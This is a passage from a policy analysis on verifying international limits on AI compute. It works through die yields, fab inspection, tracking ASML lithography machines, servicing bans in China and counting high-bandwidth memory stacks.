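At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimeter, an H100 die of 8.14 square centimeters has a yield of 44 percent, so the 10,000 wafers produce about 279,000 defect-free dies. Doubling the defect density cuts the yield to 20 percent and the output to 124,000. A phone processor of 1 square centimeter would still have a yield of 82 percent at that higher density, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

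A yield figure therefore means little without the size of the die. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's 2-nanometer yield was near 55 percent in April 2026, and the first commercial product on that process was a phone processor. If that processor measured 1 square centimeter, the formula would put the yield of an H100-sized die below 1 percent. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies would work than the formula predicts, but Samsung would still waste most of its wafer area.

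Chipmakers can also sell dies that are partly defective. The H100 design has 144 identical processing cores, and Nvidia's main version uses only 132 of them, so a die with a few broken cores can still be sold. Suppose these cores take up half the die and a defect in one does no harm elsewhere. Then only defects in the other half ruin the die, and at 0.1 defects per square centimeter the yield rises from 44 to 67 percent. The same 10,000 wafers would then supply about 419,000 usable dies. An inspector who knew the exact defect density but didn't know about the spare cores would underestimate the output by a third.

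The earlier example of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations gave a significant quantity of about 55,000 H100-equivalents. At 42 usable dies per wafer, that takes about 1,300 wafers, or 5 percent of one month's output from a fab phase that makes 25,000 wafers a month. A count at the fab has to be accurate to within 5 percent to be of much use.

### What inspectors could observe

Inspectors could get that accuracy from records that fabs already keep. They could first check the fab's log of wafer starts against deliveries of blank wafers. Each wafer then goes through about 5,000 steps, usually in a batch of 25, and the fab's software tracks it throughout.

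The photomasks used on a wafer identify the chip design being made. A photomask is a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each design needs its own set of dozens. With a log of which masks the machines used on which wafers, inspectors would be able to count the wafers the fab made of each design.

Before a wafer is cut, the fab or a testing company tests each die electrically and records which ones work. The good and rejected dies from 10,000 H100 wafers should total about 630,000. Inspectors could watch the rejects being destroyed, since a fab could otherwise declare good dies as scrap and keep them.

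Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate an upper bound on a fab's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and could examine sample chips partway through production. The upper bounds would be loose, but they wouldn't depend on the fab's own records. An inspectorate would also want answers to the questions IFP has drafted for US officials to ask TSMC about export licenses, such as how many wafers it starts each month on a given process and how much of that capacity it plans to move to newer processes.

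TSMC's largest fabs run on one central control system, with shared process recipes and yield tracking. Inspectors could in principle use that system to follow production across campuses. But it also makes it easier for TSMC to move products between campuses, so counting output at only some of them would miss a lot of it.

### Phone chips on the same lines

In the second quarter of 2026, smartphone chips brought in 22 percent of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing 66 percent, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The high-performance computing category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips as well as AI chips.

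Inspectors couldn't monitor only the AI lines, because no line is permanently dedicated to AI chips. TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometer processes share 85 to 90 percent of their machines, and the company is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production to meet demand. IFP says TSMC can also switch a line between versions of the 5-nanometer process by changing settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main machines.

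This makes every leading-edge phone-chip fab a potential AI fab. If the owner had the masks for an H100-type die, a fab phase making 25,000 wafers a month could switch to producing between 700,000 and a million usable dies a month, at the yields calculated above. The first dies would be ready after a few months, the time it takes to process a wafer. The supply of memory and packaging would then limit the number of finished chips.

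One reply is that AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, acknowledges in its notes to a draft treaty that some of the same processes also produce phone chips. But it says current AI chips can be distinguished by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

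An inspector can usually tell a finished AI chip from other chips, but this is harder at the fab because the memory hasn't been added yet. Matrix circuits are a poor guide on their own, since phone processors have them too. Die size is a better guide. A wafer holds about 63 H100 dies but about 640 phone processors of 1 square centimeter, so an inspector could tell the two apart by looking at the wafer. However, the largest gaming processors are nearly as big as AI dies and also have matrix circuits.

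Die size also fails to identify an AI chip when the designer splits the chip into smaller dies. AMD's MI300X spreads its calculating circuits over eight dies, each about as big as a phone processor. The circuits that connect to the memory are on other dies, which TSMC makes on an older process. An inspector who saw only the wafers with the calculating dies would find neither a large die nor a memory connection. AMD split the chip for commercial reasons, and a state that wanted to deceive inspectors could go further.

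The best remedy is probably to register designs. Every set of masks would need a register entry stating what the chip is for, and inspectors would compare sample dies with the entries. This would classify honest companies' products quite reliably. A cheat would have to design a disguised chip and get it through production without anyone at the fab reporting it, which is much harder than mislabeling a box of wafers. The register would need a definition of an AI chip that applies to a bare die. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centers. Inspectors could apply the performance tests to a design file, but a cheat would evade the marketing test by not marketing the chip.

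### Hiding a fab

Commercial fabs are very conspicuous. The one Samsung is equipping in Taylor, Texas, is 400 meters across, according to Bloomingbit's *Samsung's Texas Taylor Fab Nears Startup*. Fabs also need a lot of power and very pure water around the clock, and Wasil and colleagues think satellites could find secret ones by their appearance and heat.

Commercial fabs are large because size lowers the operating cost per wafer. TSMC classes a fab that makes about 10,000 wafers a month as "mini" and rates its operating costs as high. A state that wanted 55,000 H100-type chips a year would need only about 730 wafers a month, even if just 10 percent of its dies worked. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that states can't do something just because companies avoid it to save money, and say a violator might spend billions of dollars. A fab this small could fit inside an ordinary industrial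 building, and satellites might well miss it.

Staff and suppliers would be harder to hide. A small fab needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does, and few people can make those machines work together. Global Semi Research expects a staff shortage to delay three of TSMC's planned phases until 2028. The machines come from a few companies that would know where they had installed them, and customs records could show unusual imports of parts. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would likely prevent covert chip production for years, though they worry that highly capable AI could help someone find another way to make chips.

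The case against a secret fab depends more on the machines and people it needs than on the building, so it is weaker for a state that already has both. For example, Samsung has a research line with EUV machines at Hwaseong, and a line like that could make a few hundred wafers a month without new construction. An agreement would therefore have to cover research lines as well as production fabs.

### How long a new fab takes

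Recent projects give some idea of how soon capacity could appear in a new place.

| Project | Process | Start | Volume output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first fab | 4 nm | Construction began 2021 | Late 2024 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2 nm | Groundbreaking November 2022 | Planned for 2027 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Under construction by January 2025 | Planned for 2028 |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden | 28 to 12 nm | Under construction by August 2024 | Still under construction in June 2026 |
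| TSMC, Tainan, extra fab | 3 nm | Announced October 2026 | Planned for first half of 2028 |

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix took more than three years to go from construction to volume output. It was still increasing production in July 2026, six years after the company announced the project, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The final stage should be quicker at the second fab there. The building is complete, machines are arriving, and TSMC expects volume output in the third quarter of 2027.

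Samsung's fab in Taylor will have taken more than four years, though Samsung originally planned for less than two. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Samsung meant to start in October 2024 but fell behind because it had trouble securing orders. Tom's Hardware also cites yield problems. A government that wanted chips regardless of cost wouldn't have to wait for customers, so the Taylor delay is a poor guide to how long a determined state would need.

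The Japanese and European projects provide less evidence about speed. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware listed construction at Kumamoto as stalled, after TSMC changed its plans for the fab from a 7-nanometer-class process to 3 nanometers. By October, TSMC said the project was going well. The Dresden fab will make chips for cars and industry on processes too old for current AI chips, but inspectors would still want to know if its owners decided to upgrade it.

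Building next to an existing fab is much faster. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC expects its newest factory in Tainan to reach volume output less than two years after the decision to build it. Global Semi Research says a new phase typically reaches its full 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting up. Converting an older line avoids most of the construction. The fastest growth would therefore happen at campuses where inspectors already work, which would give them advance warning. The extra capacity would still matter under an agreement that allows production, because a state that later broke out of the agreement would keep it.

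All of these projects also had a company with a working process behind them. TSMC's chief executive says that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume, and that there are "no shortcuts". He has an interest in making his business look hard to copy, but Samsung's experience supports his claim, because it still struggles with yield despite having money, machines and decades of practice. For a state with no leading-edge industry and no help from these companies, five to seven years looks like a minimum. China is in a different position because it already makes its own AI chips.

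### Trade secrets

Fab owners have good reason to object to inspectors. A process recipe covers thousands of steps, and a rival that learned even part of it could save years of work. The logs inspectors would want also show what customers such as Apple and Nvidia plan to sell. Fab workers would suspect inspectors from a rival country of spying, whether they were Chinese inspectors in Taiwan or American inspectors in China.

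Wasil and colleagues propose giving inspectors limited access, enough to check compliance but not enough to learn secrets. They describe this for inspections in general and don't work out the details for fabs. They cite the chemical industry, where inspectors for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a plant, agree on an inspection plan, and then examine the site and its records. When one state demands a short-notice inspection of another under the chemical weapons treaty, the plant may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers beforehand.

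Inspectors could monitor a fab without learning its process recipes. They need to know how many wafers went in, which masks the fab used, and how many good and bad dies came out, but not the temperatures, gases or timings. They could do much of the work at the gate, because fabs usually ship dies as whole wafers, which are far harder to hide than finished chips. A fab phase making 25,000 wafers a month would ship them in about 1,000 sealed boxes of 25. The masks are more sensitive because they contain the chip design, but inspectors could check most of them by serial number and examine only a few samples on the fab's premises.

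Limited access can't protect the yield, though, because anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out can calculate it. Yield is among chipmakers' most closely guarded figures. The reports that put Samsung's at 55 percent, an outside estimate, also suggested that Qualcomm might take work back to TSMC because of it. An agreement could restrict who sees the figure but not hide it from the inspectorate altogether. Under INFCIRC/153, states can object to individual inspectors, and fab owners would probably demand at least the same right.

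## Lithography machines and their servicing

Only ASML sells EUV machines, so an inspectorate that knew where all of them were would know every place that could make logic dies with EUV.

The machines are also hard to lose track of. Each is roughly the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). It has more than 100,000 components, and TrendForce (2025) reports that ASML makes only about 15 percent of the parts itself and has more than 5,150 suppliers. A state that wanted an undeclared machine would have to divert a finished one or reproduce much of that supply network.

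Monitors could begin by counting EUV machines at the gate of ASML's factory in the Netherlands, as monitors under the INF Treaty counted missiles leaving missile plants. Each machine ships in sections, so they would also have to count the main modules.

### Where the machines are

In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's leaders and raised the concern that an EUV machine had reached China despite export controls. ASML responded with a document, which Bloomberg later reviewed, listing 314 EUV machines in use worldwide, 26 decommissioned and none in China, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. Makers of logic dies own many of the 314, but memory makers use EUV too, and a few machines are in research centers.

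ASML's newest type of machine, High NA EUV, prints even finer features. Ten were running at four customers in September, and three more were being shipped or installed, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026).

DUV machines are much more common. The best ones, called immersion machines, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML shipped 131 of them in 2025, according to *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling). WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) estimates China has received about 343 since 2012.

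| Machines | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, in use worldwide | 314 | Spring 2026 |
| EUV, decommissioned | 26 | Spring 2026 |
| High NA EUV, in use | 10 | September 2026 |
| Immersion DUV, shipped worldwide in one year | 131 | 2025 |
| Immersion DUV, delivered to China since 2012 | About 343 | Early 2026 |

The total number of EUV machines will grow. ASML is expanding its capacity, demand for its machines will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers already want to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). The long wait would help inspectors, because ASML's order book shows which customers plan to expand, years before their new production lines start.

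### How many wafers one machine allows

A lithography machine limits how many wafers a fab can finish. Each wafer goes through the machine many times, once for each mask, and each of these passes is an exposure. If a month has 720 hours, the limit for one machine is:

$$\text{finished wafers per month} \leq \frac{\text{exposures per hour} \times \text{share of time working} \times 720}{\text{exposures per finished wafer}}$$

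If an EUV machine exposes 160 wafers an hour, works 80 percent of the time and must expose each wafer 20 times, it performs about 92,000 exposures a month, enough for about 4,600 finished wafers. The table shows how much the number of finished wafers changes when one of the inputs changes. All the values are illustrative.

| Machine | Wafers per hour | Share of time working | Exposures per finished wafer | Finished wafers per month |
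|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, base case | 160 | 80% | 20 | 4,600 |
| EUV, faster | 220 | 80% | 20 | 6,300 |
| EUV, more downtime | 160 | 60% | 20 | 3,500 |
| EUV, fewer exposures | 160 | 80% | 10 | 9,200 |
| Immersion DUV alone | 300 | 80% | 60 | 2,900 |

Speed depends on the model and on how much light the pattern needs. The working share has to allow for repairs, test wafers and wafers that the fab exposes again after a mistake. The number of exposures varies most, because each process uses EUV for a different number of layers, and memory generally needs it for fewer layers than logic. That number is part of the process recipe. Inspectors who didn't want to rely on the fab for it could assume the lowest plausible figure, but this would loosen the limit.

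The limit is too loose to be much use worldwide. At 4,600 wafers a month each, 314 machines could support about 1.4 million, whereas the forecasts for TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometer lines total only 270,000. TSMC's 5-nanometer lines, Samsung, Intel, the memory makers and older, slower machines account for part of the gap. The calculation is more useful at a single site. For example, a fab with two EUV machines that reports 20,000 finished wafers a month must be buying wafers elsewhere, using another process or misreporting.

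By the same arithmetic, one machine could do the EUV exposures for the significant quantity in the earlier example, about 1,300 wafers, in under nine days. The significant quantity of EUV machines is therefore clearly one, although a thief would still need the rest of a fab to make chips.

### What ASML learns from its machines

ASML installs the machines, so it initially knows each one's model, address and owner. Its engineers return repeatedly and can see whether a machine is running, whether the owner has altered it and whether new equipment has arrived beside it. Orders for spare parts roughly indicate how much a machine is used, because parts of the light source wear out faster the more it runs. When ASML updates the software, it can also see which optional features the owner has.

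Remote diagnostics let ASML monitor its EUV machines between visits. ASML states in its document that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in the machines, and that customers can't move one without its help. In December 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company knew the location and operating condition of every EUV machine (驱动之家, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026).

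An inspectorate would need only each lithography machine's serial number, location and monthly count of exposures. It couldn't get these from ASML just by asking, because a customer's production volume is a trade secret. It would need a law, presumably Dutch, requiring ASML to report every sale, move and retirement, and service contracts that let ASML pass on customers' data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to control exports of chip manufacturing inputs, and a register of machines would help them enforce those controls.

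Inspectors would also need to confirm that the data were genuine. An owner could disconnect a machine and claim a network fault, or send a recording of normal operation over the diagnostic link. A sealed counter that cryptographically signed its readings would make forgery harder, but someone would still have to visit whenever the signal stopped. If a state decided to break out of the agreement, the signal would only alert the other states. ASML could then withhold parts and engineers, but it is unclear how long an EUV machine would keep working without them.

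### Washington's doubts

The dispute over a supposed EUV machine in China is the closest thing so far to a test of whether ASML's records can serve as verification, and the records did not convince the US government. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they thought ASML was not acting in good faith. TechSpot reports that they accused it of shipping specialized transport equipment and other components to China. The officials published no evidence and did not claim to have proof of a complete machine there. ASML denies having sent China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. One of several possible explanations listed by Asia Times is that US officials mistook DUV equipment or spare parts for an EUV machine.

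According to Gore-Langton, Bloomberg's view was that ASML had been left to prove a negative. Inspectors with access to the factory could come close to proving that no machine was missing, using the same kind of material balance as for plutonium but with almost no measurement error. If ASML's production records showed 340 EUV machines delivered, and inspectors saw 314 in use and the remains of 26 others, no complete machine could be missing. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that one of the 314 machines was gone, inspectors would need to check 283 of them. That is a reasonable amount of work because the machines stand side by side in a limited number of fabs.

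The 26 decommissioned machines may be the harder part of monitoring, because retired machines can supply spare parts. Inspectors would want to watch the dismantling of any machines retired in the future and track the most important modules.

If officials in Washington distrust ASML, which is based in an allied country, officials in Beijing are unlikely to accept its word about machines in Arizona and Taiwan. A treaty body could use ASML's data to decide where to look, but would need its own inspectors to confirm what was there.

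### Making do with DUV

A register of EUV machines would miss any chip made without them. To make such chips, Chinese fabs mostly use ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion machine that can print features down to 38 nanometers in one exposure. To print finer features, a fab splits the pattern among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, slightly offset. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly. WinFuture gives the NXT:1980i's machine-to-machine alignment accuracy as 2.5 nanometers.

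Making advanced chips with repeated DUV exposures works, but it is expensive. Each extra exposure requires another mask and more etching, and adds another chance of misalignment, so costs rise and yields fall. TSMC made 7-nanometer chips with DUV, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used it to pack transistors more closely by one measure than Intel does in its newest process, according to the HotHardware article *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, found that China still can't make 5-nanometer chips at scale, and credits the ban on EUV sales.

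Machine time is unlikely to limit China's chip production. In the DUV example in the table, one machine supports about 2,900 finished wafers a month. If each wafer holds 63 dies of the H100's size and one in five works, that is about 435,000 good dies a year, and five machines would be enough for two million. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expected China's several hundred DUV machines to be capable of printing millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, which is plausible if machine time is the only constraint.

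A register of DUV machines would be much harder to compile than one for EUV. CTS thinks 270 of the 343 immersion machines delivered to China are NXT:1980i models, and that Chinese companies bought 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The 2025 figure would be about two-thirds of the immersion machines ASML shipped that year. WinFuture notes that nobody can confirm these numbers from ASML's published accounts, and that it is unclear how many of the machines still run. Older DUV machines, which don't use immersion, would add many more to the register. In 2023 ASML was aiming for a capacity of 600 DUV machines of all kinds per year. A correction to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) explains that a mistranslation had turned this into 600 machines for China. Most DUV machines make ordinary chips, so inspectors would spend nearly all their time on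 machines that have nothing to do with AI.

Even a complete log of exposures wouldn't show which chips a machine had made. ASML's head in China, quoted by TMTPost (2023), said one machine could process more than 300 wafers an hour, with each wafer needing around 100 flashes of light. Each flash usually covers a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 millimeters, which could hold half a dozen phone processors or a single H100 die that nearly fills it. The machine does the same work in both cases, so inspectors would still need the fab's log of masks to know which chips it had made.

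### Who may service machines in China

US pressure has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for better immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. In September 2024, it extended the requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said technological developments had made exporting these machines riskier, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. The government can still approve individual sales.

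The next dispute is over servicing, which ASML was still providing for machines in China as of late 2026. The MATCH Act, which members of both houses of the US Congress introduced in April, would stop much of this work. Tom's Hardware reports that it would ban selling immersion machines to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to align their rules. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, neither chamber had held a floor vote by August. The bill was still only a proposal in early December.

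The US administration may not wait for Congress to pass the MATCH Act. Dutch media reported in August that the administration was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). The Dutch government and ASML oppose the act, which could cost the company up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

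The case for a service ban rests on how little outsiders can check what happens to machines in China. According to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, US officials need advance permission from the Chinese authorities to see where a machine has gone. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the visitors. Meanwhile, a fab can move a machine, upgrade it or use it for an undeclared purpose. The Congressional Research Service also notes that US officials have had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, and that some Chinese companies put on a US trade blacklist in September 2025 were accused of passing restricted equipment to SMIC.

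The committee's main example of a servicing gap is a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and engineers from other companies. The upgrades helped them keep making 7-nanometer chips for phones and AI. The committee also points to Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai but was not on the US blacklist. By the time the United States and its allies agree that such a fab is advanced, it may already have every machine it needs. The committee therefore wants US regulators to treat servicing any US-controlled machine in an advanced Chinese fab as a violation, even if the original sale was legal.

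*光刻机巨头* (王一, 2026) reports that Fouquet argued against a ban at an event in November 2026. He said ASML knows the condition of its machines because it services them. If ASML left, the machines wouldn't necessarily stop, but ASML would lose control over them. He said someone else would immediately start servicing them under another brand, as had already happened with other companies' equipment.

ASML has a financial interest in this argument, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But the upgrades described by the Financial Times support the claim that others can service DUV machines. They also suggest that ASML's presence in China is worth less than Fouquet implies, because they happened while the company was still allowed to service machines there.

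A service ban may slow Chinese production, but it would also remove the outsiders who regularly see the machines, and that loss would matter more for a compute agreement than it does for export controls. An agreement could instead provide ASML's parts and engineers only for machines that report their exposures. If Fouquet is right about how quickly others would take over the servicing, the threat to withdraw it would be weak for DUV machines. The threat would be much stronger for EUV machines, but China has none from ASML.

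### China's own machines

ASML has had close to 100 percent of China's lithography market for nearly 30 years, according to Fouquet. But in late July 2026, The Information and then Reuters reported that a Chinese state-owned company had started mass production of immersion DUV machines and planned to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The first customers include SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

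Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which was established in August 2023 and has about $1 billion in registered capital. The name comes from a single anonymous source (Tom's Hardware, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

Forecasts of when such machines will be good enough vary widely. The bank UBS expects China to make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article on Aishengna gives 2038 as the date by which China will have its own viable machine for 7-nanometer chips. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine can sell in large numbers for older processes long before it can align exposures well enough for newer ones.

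Twenty machines a year is a lot for an inspectorate, although analysts at JPMorgan, quoted by Sterling, think it is too few to do more than limited damage to ASML, even in the medium term. If the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 could do 7-nanometer work at only a third of the speed in the DUV example, they would still support about 24,000 finished wafers a month.

Service bans would probably increase demand for Chinese lithography machines. A Chinese fab would normally avoid a slower domestic machine, but it might accept one if the United States could cut off servicing for the fab's foreign machines. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that US export controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

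China's work on EUV is less advanced and more secret. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team had finished it in early 2025, and it was running but had not yet made working chips. Tom's Hardware says no primary source ever confirmed earlier Chinese media reports that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026.

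UBS estimates from patents for light sources and lasers that China's EUV program is roughly where ASML's was in 2004, about fifteen years before ASML began mass production. China could move faster than ASML did, because it knows the technology works and can study the finished product. Patents are also a poor guide to a program that a state wants to hide, and the press did not report on the Shenzhen prototype until most of a year after its completion.

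A five-year agreement could probably rely on ASML's monopoly on EUV machines that work in mass production. A longer one would have to register Chinese machines as well, starting with Aishengna's DUV models. The company that installed and serviced those machines would belong to the state under inspection, so inspectors would have to watch its factory as closely as the fabs it supplied.

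## High-bandwidth memory lines

Leading-edge fabs and their lithography machines make phone processors as well as AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better marker of AI chip production, because nearly every leading AI chip contains it and phone processors don't. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls HBM joined to a processor with CoWoS packaging "the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips". It also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

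### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM starts out as DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and phones. The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026), but HBM dies have their own design, with room for vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). To make these, machines etch thousands of narrow holes into each die and fill them with copper, usually before the wafer gets its upper layers of wiring.

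The wafers then go to a stacking line. Machines grind the back of each wafer until it is thinner than a sheet of paper and the ends of the vias show. A saw cuts the wafer into dies, and bonding machines stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. According to IFP, SK hynix fuses the connections with heat and fills the gaps with a material that hardens, while Samsung and Micron press the dies together with adhesive film between them. A twelve-high stack can't be taller than an eight-high one, so its dies have to be thinner.

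One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of working, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks will. Makers therefore test the dies before stacking them and then test each finished stack. Samsung's yield for HBM4, the newest generation, rose from below 60 percent in February 2026 to nearly 80 percent in August, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026).

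A DRAM line becomes recognizable as an HBM line when it starts making through-silicon vias. Before that step, an HBM wafer looks much like any other memory wafer, and inspectors would have to check the masks to tell them apart. After it, they could count the vias on a sample die under a microscope. Some image sensors and server memory modules also have these vias, so a threshold would help. IFP notes that US export rules already class DRAM as advanced if a die has more than 3,000 of them.

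For finished stacks, the US rules limit bandwidth divided by area, and CSIS gives the limit for exports to China as 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, moves about 1,200 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimeters, so its ratio is about 10. Both tests are easier to apply than any test of whether a bare logic die is meant for AI.

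### Three makers and their plants

Memory makers measure HBM capacity in DRAM wafers per month. Samsung was processing around 150,000 for HBM in September 2026, half of them for HBM4, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). The same article cites industry estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 each for Samsung and SK hynix. Micron had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 in 2025, and an unnamed source expected it to reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. The three would then have a combined capacity of 400,000 to 500,000 wafers a month. In March, IFP reported that Samsung's own target for the end of the year was about 250,000, which now looks out of reach unless that target and TrendForce's figure for September measure different things.

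| Maker | Site | Work on HBM | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Icheon, South Korea | DRAM and stacking | Running |
| SK hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | DRAM and stacking | Running and expanding |
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | Under construction |
| SK hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking | Under construction |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM | Running and expanding |
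| Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea | Stacking | Running and expanding |
| Samsung | Onyang, South Korea | Stacking | Under construction |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | Running and expanding |
| Micron | Taiwan | DRAM and stacking | Running and expanding |
| Micron | Singapore | Stacking | Installing machines |

Four of these sites stack HBM now, and seven will by the end of 2029 if the projects stay on schedule. That is few enough for permanent inspection teams. HBM stacking is also spreading from South Korea and Taiwan to Singapore and the United States.

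Cheongju is growing fastest. SK hynix opened the cleanroom of a new DRAM fab there, M15X, in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Build 19 Trillion Won Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju*. The company is also building P&T7, a packaging and testing plant. Financial News' *SK hynix speeds up Cheongju advanced packaging plant* (2026) says P&T7 will have about 60,000 square meters of packaging lines and 90,000 of testing lines, and that SK hynix aims to finish it by the end of 2027.

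The number of DRAM fabs will grow too. In June, SK hynix brought its Yongin fab timeline forward by 12 years and warned that even this wouldn't meet demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

### How many chips a stack count allows

Each model of AI chip needs a fixed number of stacks. An inspectorate that knows how many stacks exist can therefore calculate the largest number of chips anyone could make:

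$$\text{new chips} \leq \frac{\text{stacks in storage} + \text{stacks produced}}{\text{stacks per chip}}$$

To estimate production from wafers, suppose an HBM die measures 120 square millimeters. The earlier formula for logic dies gives about 530 dies per wafer. If 65 percent of them end up in working twelve-high stacks, each wafer supplies about 29 stacks. With 400,000 wafers each month, the three makers would produce about 11 million stacks a month, enough for 1.4 million chips with eight stacks each.

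Inspectors could count the finished stacks instead of relying on such estimates. They also wouldn't need to know the yield, as long as they saw the rejects destroyed.

The table gives the number of stacks in some current chips, with computing power calculated from the makers' published 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Stacks | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
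| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Nvidia B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Google TPU v7 | HBM3E | 8 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| AMD MI355X | HBM3E | 8 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI455X | HBM4 | 12 | 10.1 | 0.84 |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Ten million stacks would be enough for 1.7 million H200s or 1.25 million Rubins. The H200s would have as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s, and the Rubins as much as 11 million. A limit on the number of stacks would therefore allow more computing power with every new generation of chips.

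Counting HBM3E and HBM4 separately removes most of this uncertainty. An HBM4 stack has twice as many data connections as an HBM3E stack, so neither fits a chip designed for the other. Computing power per stack varies by a factor of 1.9 among the chips in the table that use HBM3E, and by a factor of only 1.3 between the two that use HBM4. Inspectors would have to revise these figures whenever a new chip came out.

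Inspectors should count whole stacks, because the number of dies in a stack can vary even for the same chip. Samsung and SK hynix planned to ship Nvidia more eight-high HBM4 stacks and fewer twelve-high ones in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce. An inspector who counted only dies and assumed twelve per stack would underestimate the number of eight-high stacks by a third.

A cheat could also use fewer stacks per chip than Nvidia does. The H100 has positions for six stacks and uses five. A chip with half the usual memory would probably lose much less than half its training speed, because training reuses each piece of data more often than generating text does. The formula gives a true maximum only if inspectors assume the smallest number of stacks that a working chip could have.

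### Stockpiles and theft

HBM stacks keep for years, so a buyer could acquire them before an agreement and package them later. According to CSIS, Chinese companies acquired "massive volumes of HBM" before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. Commercial stocks also build up when chip designers postpone products. In early 2026, TrendForce forecast in its *HBM Industry Analysis* that existing inventory and AI chip delays would slow the growth of HBM shipments.

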